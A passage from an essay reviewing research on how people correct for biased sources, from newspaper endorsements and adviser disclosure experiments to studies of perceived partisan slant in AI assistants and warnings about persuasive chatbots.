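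The best evidence that people correct for slant outside the laboratory comes from American newspapers, many of which endorse a presidential candidate. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, asked whether readers gave less weight to endorsements they could have predicted.

In their model, voters know where the two candidates stand but are unsure which is more competent. A newspaper has better information: a noisy signal of how much better the Democrat is than the Republican. It endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds a threshold, *p*, and otherwise endorses the Republican. A left-leaning newspaper has a low threshold, so it will endorse a fairly weak Democrat.

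Readers see the endorsement but not the signal behind it. If they know the threshold, they can work out the average of all the signals that would have produced a Democratic endorsement. When signals follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that average is φ(*p*) ÷ (1 − Φ(*p*)), where φ(*p*) is the height of the curve at the threshold and Φ(*p*) is the share of the curve below it. Knight and Chiang call this average the endorsement's credibility. A Democratic endorsement has a credibility of just under 0.2 if the newspaper backs the Democrat 90% of the time, 0.8 if it backs each party equally often, and nearly 1.1 if it backs the Democrat only 35% of the time. By the same principle, the partisan commentator's criticism of a bill meant more than praise.

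Newspapers don't publish their thresholds, so Knight and Chiang estimated them based on which candidate a newspaper's readers preferred before the endorsement and which company owned the newspaper. They calculated that the New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, while the Dallas Morning News had a 17% chance.

Knight and Chiang then used a survey that had interviewed hundreds of Americans a day in the months before the 2000 and 2004 elections and asked which newspaper they read most. About 12% of the 32,014 people in the sample were interviewed after their newspaper published its endorsement, and Knight and Chiang compared their voting intentions with those of readers of the same newspaper who were interviewed earlier. This avoids the problem that liberals choose liberal newspapers, which would otherwise make any newspaper look persuasive.

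Readers did respond more to credible endorsements. The estimates for five large newspapers in 2000 show the pattern.

| Newspaper | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Candidate it endorsed | Readers who switched to that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
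| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

Knight and Chiang also tested whether endorsements had any influence beyond what their credibility would justify. Readers who ignored slant would be moved equally by every endorsement, while readers who corrected for it fully would be moved only as much as each endorsement's credibility justified. Full correction fitted the data better. If readers correct fully, a newspaper cannot help its favourite party on average by being biased. For example, nine predictable endorsements of Democrats move readers slightly to the left, and one surprising endorsement of a Republican moves them back by the same total amount.

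That finding comes as close as any in this research to showing that ordinary people correct fully for a slant, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Each figure in the table is an endorsement's credibility multiplied by 2.9 percentage points, a number Knight and Chiang estimated from all the newspapers together, so the table doesn't measure each newspaper's readers separately. The estimate is clearly above zero in the main analysis and in 2004, but not in 2000 alone, or when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from its city's residents instead of its readers. The test for full correction is too imprecise to rule out partial correction. Its margin of error allows for every endorsement moving readers by up to 1.3 points regardless of credibility, and the average endorsement moved them by only about 1 point.

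The New York Times may instead have moved few readers because nearly all of them already supported Gore. Knight and Chiang checked this by looking only at readers who called themselves moderates, and the effect of credibility grew stronger. But their design makes it hard to distinguish readers who carefully corrected for slant from readers who ignored the most partisan newspapers and listened to the rest. The surprising endorsements in their list of large newspapers came from newspapers near the middle, such as the Denver Post, and none came from a strongly partisan newspaper that broke with its party, so both kinds of reader would have behaved in much the same way. They would react differently if the New York Times endorsed a Republican, because readers who correct for slant would be greatly impressed and readers who ignore partisan newspapers would not care.

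Endorsements are also an easy case, because an endorsement is openly an opinion, names one of two candidates, and comes from a newspaper that many of its readers have known for years. Slanted news coverage is harder to spot. Knight and Chiang cite a study by DellaVigna and Kaplan, who compared towns where Fox News had and hadn't become available, and estimated that the channel convinced 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. Viewers who fully allowed for a channel's slant would not, on average, shift toward that slant.

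### Warned about the adviser

In the laboratory, researchers can set the true answer and measure how far people's answers are from it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) did this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the work more fully and adds a second experiment on house prices.

The coin experiment divided 147 students into advisers and guessers. The advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The guessers read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and less for a worse one. In one version, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. The guessers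 learned about this conflict in only one of those two versions, from a note in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested $16.48. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested $20.16 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict of interest, and their advice was worse, at $24.16, when the guessers had been warned. Warned guessers took more off the suggestions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. With the warning, guessers' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69 and their average earnings fell from $1.59 a jar to $1.25, while the advisers' earnings rose.

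This experiment is easy to overread. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, which was almost exactly right, but only by luck. People tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar, and the exaggerated advice happened to offset this on average, while individual guesses were scattered widely on both sides of the true amount. A guesser who subtracted a sensible amount from inflated advice could therefore end up further from the truth.

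The house-price experiment avoided the problem by using a subject that people could judge better. It paired 135 guessers with advisers for four rounds, each on a house that had recently sold in Pittsburgh. Both saw a photograph, a map and a description of the house, but only advisers saw the tax assessment and the prices of similar houses. Advisers also privately recorded their own estimate of the sale price, which lets us measure how much they exaggerated and how much of the exaggeration the guessers removed.

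| Average per house | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, guesser told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration by the adviser | $1,100 | $31,400 | $51,600 |
| Amount the guesser took off | $600 | $11,200 | $25,600 |
| Exaggeration left over | $500 | $20,100 | $26,000 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Guessers did correct better with disclosure, removing 50% of the exaggeration instead of 36%. If the advisers had gone on exaggerating by $31,400, this would have cut the leftover error from about $20,000 to about $16,000. But the advisers exaggerated by another $20,000, and the guessers finished worse off than they would have without disclosure. They also didn't seem to learn from experience, although they kept the same adviser throughout and were told the true prices of the second and third houses before their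 next guesses. Two rounds of feedback is not much practice, but most house buyers get less, because they never learn what the houses they turned down sold for.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest would make advisers less honest. First, advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice will exaggerate it to compensate. In a follow-up study, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure did this, though a smaller group became more restrained for fear that obvious exaggeration would put listeners off. Second, misleading listeners feels fairer once they know about the conflict. In a further study, participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if a disclosure had come first.

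Both reasons require an adviser who knows about the disclosure and changes the advice because of it. A television pundit whose party everyone knows roughly fits that description, but an AI assistant may not, because a label on a website doesn't by itself change the model's answers. The developer, however, could feel less obliged to reduce the model's slant after disclosing it.

Disclosure can also fail even when it makes people rightly suspicious. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice that offered different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, and about 92% of people preferred it when choosing on their own. Some advisers would get a prize only if the other person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 81% of people who knew about the conflict followed the advice, compared with 52% of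 those who didn't. Those who knew trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing because it would have looked like an accusation or a refusal to help. The effect was much weaker when people learned about the conflict privately from someone else. A viewer at home is under no such pressure from a pundit, so the result is more relevant to doctors and financial advisers than to political commentary.

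### Why people stop short

Psychologists' standard explanation for under-correction is anchoring. People start their own estimate from a number they have just heard and don't move far enough away from it, even if they know the number is worthless. In a mock-jury study that Cain describes, jurors read a plaintiff's request for damages. The median award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer suggested between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested between $50 million and $150 million. Every juror knew whose side the lawyer was on, and the judge had told them that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

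Cain and Moore tried warning people about the direction of the slant. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to get them to answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth that somebody "may have been trying" to influence them in one direction or the other. The students' estimates shifted strongly towards the suggested answers, and the four warnings made no detectable difference.

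People did worse here than in the house-price experiment, where a warning at least increased the correction. One difference is that most people given a population figure have little else to go on, whereas those guessing house prices could look at the house's size, age and location. This matters for politics, where many people have little knowledge of their own to weigh against what a commentator tells them. Readers may have done so well with endorsements because they already knew a good deal about Gore and Bush, and because an endorsement gave them no number to anchor on.

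### Learning a slant from experience

In the experiments so far, participants were told about the bias or already knew about it. Pundits' audiences often have to learn about it by watching. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) studied that kind of learning experimentally in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*.

Two hundred people played the manager of an art gallery. In each round they chose one of two paintings, and the gallery sold a copy at auction. The paintings' average prices ranged from $17 to $29, and players earned more by choosing the more valuable ones. After each sale an art agency estimated the price. Some agencies' estimates averaged $3 too high, others averaged $3 too low, and others were right on average. All the agencies also made random errors. Players knew that agencies might be biased by the kind of art they had dealt with before, but not which agencies were biased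 or how.

For the first 24 rounds with a pair of agencies, players saw the true price and an agency's estimate, so they could learn each agency's slant. For the next 48 rounds, with new paintings, they saw only the estimates. The slant was a constant, which is probably the easiest kind to correct.

After the first stage, players could sort the agencies into high, low and accurate much better than chance. They also used this knowledge, and were less likely to choose a painting again when an estimate came from a flattering agency than when the same estimate came from a neutral one. But they corrected too little, so overall they still chose a painting again more often after a flattering agency had priced it than after a neutral one had.

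Vidal-Perez and colleagues calculated the corrections by fitting a learning model to the players' choices. Compared with how they treated neutral agencies, players took $1.90 off estimates that were $3 too high and added $0.95 to estimates that were $3 too low. They removed 63% of the flattering slant and 32% of the unflattering one, though the difference could be chance. The average is just under half, about the same as in the house-price experiment with disclosure, despite very different methods. Players also learned from biased agencies as quickly as from neutral ones, so they were not dismissing the biased ones.

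Players may have corrected too little partly because correcting barely helped them in this game. Any agency could price any painting, so an uncorrected slant raised or lowered players' estimates of all the paintings alike and seldom changed which one looked best. Players who noticed this had little reason to try harder. In politics, however, a partisan commentator praises one party's policies and criticizes the other's, so an uncorrected slant changes how the two compare.

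Players also chose worse in the first stage, when they could see the true prices, than in the second, when they could not. Vidal-Perez and colleagues think working out the agencies' slants distracted players from the paintings. In their simulations, players would have done slightly better overall if they had ignored the slants and concentrated on the art. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*, still reports incomplete correction but no longer mentions this harm to players' choices, so the harm is the less secure finding. If it holds, someone who follows politics to learn about housing policy may learn more about the commentators than about the policy.

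### Seeing a slant that isn't there

The most worrying result in the gallery experiment was that, once the true prices had disappeared, players tended to see neutral agencies as biased. They tended to decide that a neutral agency ran too low if they had also been dealing with a flattering one, and too high if they had also been dealing with an unflattering one.

Under-correction alone can produce this mistake. Suppose a painting is worth $23. The flattering agency says $26, and a player who takes off $1.90 concludes that the painting is worth $24.10. When the neutral agency then says $23, that looks $1.10 too low. The player must either lower their estimate of the painting or decide that the agency is slanted. A player who decides the agency is slanted will start correcting for a slant that doesn't exist. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that people who follow left-leaning or right-leaning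 media may come to see neutral commentators as leaning the other way for the same reason.

Political psychologists call a similar pattern the hostile media effect. People who feel strongly about an issue tend to see balanced coverage as slanted against them. In the classic demonstration, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. At least one group must have been wrong about the direction of any slant, and would have corrected for it the wrong way.

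The gallery experiment and the hostile media effect probably have different causes, since the players had no loyalty to any agency, while the students cared a great deal about the conflict. But in both cases, a source that takes no side can look slanted, and people on opposite sides can see it as slanted in opposite directions.

People also make mistakes when choosing which biased sources to consult. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (2021), had participants guess which of two things was true after consulting one of two sources with opposite biases. The more informative source sometimes leaned towards the participant's existing belief and sometimes against it. Many participants chose the source that leaned their way in either case, and a smaller number habitually chose the one that leaned against them. The task was abstract and non-political,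 so party loyalty can't explain the result. The participants seem to have misunderstood which source was more informative.

Together with the used-car experiments, this suggests that people correct least for the sources they hear from most. The seller's agents took only $15 off an estimate from the seller's friend. A partisan viewer who mainly watches commentators on their own side is likely to apply a similarly weak correction to most of what they hear, and a stronger one only to what they hear from commentators they seldom watch.

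### How high a standard pundits set

Sperber and colleagues are right that people have the skill to correct for bias. People showed it with cars, houses and paintings, and probably with newspapers. The skill helps, but removing only half of a slant may not be enough. In the earlier example of a forecast that runs 3 points too high, a viewer who did so would still expect the losing party to win with 50.5% of the vote.

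Half is a rough figure. It comes from two experiments that didn't involve politics, one with strangers who wanted to mislead and one with agencies that had no motive at all. Regular viewers could be better at correcting for a pundit's slant, since they have had years to get to know the pundit, while participants had only 24 rounds with an art agency. The newspaper evidence doesn't rule this out. But viewers rarely get a correct answer to compare with a pundit's opinion, and they often share the pundit's politics. Both conditions make correction harder than it was in the laboratory, so it would be optimistic to expect most viewers to do much better than half.

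Users of AI assistants would therefore only need to correct in the right direction, and part of the way, to do as well as a pundit's audience. People's incomplete correction for human sources also strengthens the case for making the assistant's answers more even-handed. But the people who removed about half of the slant had either read a plain statement of the adviser's incentive or seen 24 rounds of true prices. The guessers who had no warning about their adviser removed only about a third. A pundit's viewers usually know the pundit's party, so they at least know which way to correct. Users of an AI assistant can match them only if they suspect that the assistant leans and have some idea which way.

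## Whether users think an AI takes sides

It is hard to establish whether users think an AI assistant takes sides, partly because people often confuse three things: whether users think the assistant is neutral, whether they trust it enough to rely on it, and whether its answers change their opinions.

Thinking that an AI assistant is neutral is different from trusting it or being persuaded by it. A conservative who asks ChatGPT about a housing bill may be sure that it leans left, rely on it anyway because it usually gets the numbers right, and end up liking the bill more than before. Her neighbour may think that ChatGPT has no politics and still ignore it because it once gave him a court case that didn't exist. Of the three, only the belief that an assistant is neutral removes the reason to correct for its bias. But trust and persuasion are easier to measure, and people often cite evidence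 about them as if it showed that users think AI is neutral.

### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, did much to develop the idea that people assume machines are objective, which he calls the machine heuristic. This mental shortcut leads people to judge a source by the fact that it is a machine, before they have looked at what it produces. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar et al. had 160 people make airline reservations and found that they were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who already believed strongly in the heuristic disclosed more than others to the machine but not to the human agent, which suggests that the belief made the difference.

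That experiment was about security, and a machine can seem safe with a card number without seeming politically neutral. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) develops a seven-item scale to measure how strongly a person holds the belief, and identifies six sets of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Of these, only fairness comes close to political neutrality.

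Not everyone has a favourable view of machines. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive version of the heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. They studied automated moderation of online posts and found that they could partly predict which version a person would apply from how trusting that person was. Someone with the negative view might expect a chatbot to handle a political question clumsily without expecting it to take a side, let alone a particular one.

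He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, cite a 2023 experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman in which just labeling a source as AI reduced how much partisan bias people saw in it. This makes Maynard's claim that an assistant seems to have no side plausible as an account of first impressions. It is weaker evidence of what people think after they have read an assistant's answers.

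### What people see when they compare answers

Andrew Hall, who proposed letting users choose an assistant's perspective, studied this question with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, then asked Americans to rate the slant of the answers. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written which, so a company's reputation could not affect the ratings.

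On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. They saw the second most in the models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its models as unbiased.

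Hall and his co-authors repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that people rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning, and that only Google's Gemini did not get a noticeably left-leaning score. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats or independents, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

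The hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw a slant to the left, but it would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right. When people on both sides agree that an answer leans left, they are probably responding to something in the text. Their agreement doesn't show how far the answer is from the truth. Hall says contested questions of this kind have no correct answer to measure against, so the ratings show which way an answer leans relative to what Americans regard as neutral.

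These results suggest that ordinary people can tell which way an answer is slanted, which is encouraging for the hope that users can correct for bias. But the study made this easier than it is in everyday use. Respondents compared two answers, while a user normally sees only one. The researchers also asked them to look for slant, and some of the answers openly took a side. In one answer, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Slant would be harder to spot in an answer that discusses both sides but leaves out the best argument for one of them.

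Hall and his co-authors also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the resulting answers. Participants also rated the neutral answers as better, and were more likely to trust them and to say they would consider using the model. These answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". Google's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

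Such a change could improve an answer while making any remaining slant harder to correct. The study measured how neutral the answers seemed, and part of that impression may come from their tone. If an assistant sounds careful but still gives one side's arguments more space, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that models do, its users will have less reason to correct for the slant. Hall warns that people may see factually incorrect answers as neutral and correct ones as slanted.

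In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, although partisans rated answers that leaned their way more highly than their opponents did. This preference for unslanted answers is evidence against the fear that AI companies will have to flatter each party's supporters to keep them as customers. But people may not choose an assistant the way they rate a single answer, and there is some evidence that users are starting to choose by party.

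### Grok for Republicans, Perplexity for Democrats

On the social media platform X, users can tag an AI assistant in a reply and ask it whether a post is true. Until recently they could choose between Grok and Perplexity, an assistant from an AI search company. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity. (A later count, which *Fact-check?* (2026) cites, is 1,555,275 requests, with the same party split.)

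Both assistants were available on X, so the politics of X's users as a whole can't explain the difference. The requests are still an imperfect sign of trust. *Fact-check?* points out that some users tag an assistant to mock the person who wrote the post rather than to get an answer.

A survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* gives better evidence that at least one of these assistants has begun to acquire a party reputation, as pundits do. The researchers showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by the assistants, which made their beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, and they didn't divide this way when they knew it came from Perplexity.

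A reputation helps users correct for bias only if it is accurate, and Grok's may not be. In the same months of 2025 that Republicans were favouring Grok for fact-checks, Americans who didn't know which AI had written the answers they were reading rated Grok's as the most left-leaning. Its fact-checks don't seem to have been lenient towards Republicans either. Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, as professional fact-checkers are.

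If Grok does lean left, a Democrat who assumes that Musk's assistant favours Republicans will correct in the wrong direction, and a Republican who thinks that Grok favours their side will see no need to correct. Hall's respondents rated Grok's answers to policy questions, and its fact-checks may not lean the same way. But a user who judges an assistant by its owner's politics can still get the direction of its bias wrong.

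### Where the 90% figure comes from

In July 2026, the FTC, the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer answers towards ideological goals. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes a passage in which the agency says an unnamed AI developer found that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.

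The marketing news site PPC Land reports in *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) that the FTC took the figure from a Forbes column that cited Anthropic research. That research is very probably *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which found that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and didn't in the other 91.3%.

Anthropic used an AI model to look for 11 habits, including checking "facts and claims that matter", in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The model could detect only what users typed. A conversation therefore counted as unchecked if the user silently compared Claude's answer with what they already knew, or if they found an error by reading a newspaper and didn't come back to say so. Anthropic acknowledges both limits.

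The conversations also covered every kind of task, including many with little to check. Users more often pointed out that Claude might be missing context (20.3% of conversations) or questioned its reasoning (15.8%) than checked facts. They checked facts in 5.5% of conversations that produced something like a document or code, compared with 9.2% of the rest. Anthropic suggests that polished work may discourage questions, but also that people may test it outside the conversation.

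The study measured how often a check was visible in a conversation, which is different from how often consumers accept what they read. PPC Land's paraphrase, that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking, is even further from what the study measured, because it describes users rather than conversations. If every user checked facts in a random 8.7% of their conversations, 84% of users would have done so at least once in 20 conversations.

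Even an accurate figure for how much users check answers would be weak evidence of whether they think the assistant is neutral. People may skip a check because they trust the assistant, or because the question doesn't matter much to them. And checking the facts in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out.

### Persuasion without a reputation for neutrality

If AI persuades people because it seems impartial, telling them that they are talking to an AI should make it more persuasive. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) tested this. Participants discussed a false or unsupported political belief with GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, others to a human expert, and others to a layperson.

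The conversations made people less certain of all the false beliefs common among Democrats, and of all those common among Republicans except the ones about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. Only the human expert label, not the ChatGPT label, made the conversations more persuasive. Goel concludes that the content probably mattered more than who seemed to be delivering it.

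This weakens the pessimists' explanation of why AI is persuasive, but doesn't refute it. None of the three labels described a partisan. A layperson with no obvious stake may have seemed just as impartial as ChatGPT, in which case the ChatGPT label would have had no advantage. To find out whether seeming impartial matters, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT with someone participants expected to be biased, such as a party spokesperson. The experiment also dealt with factual beliefs that evidence could correct, and Goel doubts that the results would carry over to attitudes based on values.

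Being an AI seems to help with some audiences. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) found that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans from sharing false information posted by other Republicans. A study by Horne, cited by He, Horne and Nevo, found that warning labels from an AI worked better than labels from other sources on people who had little trust in news organizations. Both results fit the idea of deferred trust. Being an AI may therefore help little when the alternative is a respected expert, and more when it is a journalist the reader already distrusts.

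Experiments by He and colleagues give the clearest evidence that people can notice a slant and still change their minds. They built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, then rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 others chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

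Nobody told the participants which way the chatbots leaned, but they saw examples of the outlets each one used, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, and a blue or red badge on every citation. These were strong clues, and most people placed the chatbots on the correct side. When choosing between them, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. There was no neutral chatbot to choose, so these choices don't contradict Hall's finding that people prefer unslanted answers.

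Whichever chatbot they used, people generally moved towards its verdict, even when it was wrong.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, using both chatbots | Change in trust, using a chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

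People had good reason to listen to a chatbot from the other side, so this was not a complete failure to correct for bias. Both chatbots were accurate about most headlines. Even the less accurate one, which leaned right, was at least five times as likely to call a true headline true as to call a false headline true. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a verdict of "true" should raise a reader's belief in a headline from 50% to 83%.

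Someone correcting for bias would give less weight to a verdict that suits the chatbot's side than to one that goes against it. The first experiment showed some sign of this for true headlines that favoured the other party. People's trust in these headlines rose less when the chatbot confirming them seemed politically distant than when it seemed closer to the middle. But when a true headline favoured their own party, people gave a chatbot on their own side just as much weight as one on the other side, even though support from their own side's chatbot was easier to predict. The smaller rise in trust for distant chatbots did not appear with false headlines, and reluctance to accept bad news from an opponent could also explain it. If it does reflect correction, people were making the same mistake as the seller's agents in the used-car experiment, who corrected least for the source on their own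 side.

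## What happens when users know the AI is slanted

People who used He and colleagues' fact-checking chatbots could mostly see which way each one leaned without being told. In other experiments, researchers have told users about an AI's slant and measured how they responded.

Warning users that an AI is slanted often makes it less persuasive, but that alone doesn't show they are correcting for its bias, since dismissing the AI altogether would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at how users treat claims that go against the supposed slant. Users who correct for the slant still take those claims seriously, while users who dismiss the source give them less weight too, even if they keep listening and argue back.

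### Warnings about ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
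- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because they shrink factories and send jobs abroad.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Participants rated how strongly they held one of these beliefs on a scale from 0 to 4, then discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as possible for the economists' view, but to stay truthful and not invent evidence. Participants then rated the belief again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' view scored 0.

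Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens.

| What participants read first | Average fall in the belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.20 points |
| AI companies work to reduce bias, but no system is perfectly neutral | 1.17 points |
| ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | 0.93 points |
| The same, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 points |

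The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Among participants who had held the belief strongly, 22.1% of those who read this warning gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who read nothing about bias.

Both versions used true facts about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to make the same chatbot look partisan, but in opposite directions. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw him at the White House with Trump.

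DiGiuseppe and Robison had another OpenAI model compare 2,010 of the conversations in pairs and judge which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot. Afterwards they trusted AI slightly less than other participants did, and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

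The chatbot was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so there was little slant to correct for. Participants who gave its arguments less weight generally ended up less accurate. (A small discount may still have been reasonable, because a chatbot trying to be as persuasive as possible can oversell even a sound view.)

Two other results suggest that participants were resisting ChatGPT rather than correcting for a slant. First, the warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, although they described opposite slants. If ChatGPT leans left, as Americans in Andrew Hall's studies judged, the Democrats' warning was wrong. Yet it reduced persuasion at least as much as the Republicans' warning did, though the difference between the parties could be chance.

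Second, the warnings still reduced persuasion when ChatGPT argued against its supposed side. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue that rent control is harmful. A left-leaning source has no obvious reason to say so, so the argument should be at least as convincing as one from a neutral source. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings also reduced persuasion among people like this, whose mistaken belief was at odds with their own party's position. This is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the groups were smaller and the sorting is debatable. It, for instance, counts Republicans who favour buying American as out of step with their party.

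The participants reacted sensibly, since they had just read that ChatGPT might be biased against their party, and most couldn't easily tell whether its arguments about trade deficits were biased that way. But even a sensible reaction to a warning can leave a user further from the truth if the warning doesn't apply to the answer they are reading.

The strongest warning also left most of the chatbot's persuasive effect intact. If the chatbot had argued just as persuasively for a falsehood, and the warning had again reduced its influence by 28%, participants would still have moved 0.86 points in the wrong direction. The same reduction would therefore be too large for a chatbot that is right and too small for one that is wrong. People who trust a source less regardless of what it says can't avoid making one of these mistakes.

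### Told which way the AI will argue

In the ChatGPT experiment, the warnings described a slant that the chatbot's arguments may not have had. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings about chatbots that really were one-sided. The researchers instructed the chatbots to argue against each participant's existing view, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant was near the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 others discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5.

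Some participants first read a general warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side their chatbot would argue for. In one version, participants read that the AI had instructions to persuade them that the country would have many fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties.

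Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall noticeably, so they seem to have become warier of this conversation rather than of AI as a whole. Telling them the direction of the slant made almost no further difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning that named the direction reduced it by 3.5.

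Participants may already have known the direction of the slant, which is a simpler explanation than that people can't use this information. A chatbot that makes a one-sided case for a higher minimum wage reveals its direction in its first reply, so participants only needed to know that it had a motive. Knowing the direction could matter more when an answer covers both sides but gives one of them more space.

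The reduction of 48% is close to the share of the slant that people removed in the experiments on house prices and art agencies, but it doesn't mean the same thing, because the researchers in those experiments knew the slant in dollars. Nobody knows how far the participants in this one should have moved. Most of them were hearing the case against their own view, and someone who has heard only one side of the argument about zoning probably should move a little on hearing the other. Halving the movement could therefore have been too much correction or too little.

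Some of the change may not have been persuasion. People who give an answer near one end of a scale tend to give one nearer the middle the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. If that accounts for part of the change, the warnings removed more than half of the real persuasion. Orchinik and Rand leave to future research the question of how to make people more discerning instead of just more sceptical.

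### Noticing a slant without a warning

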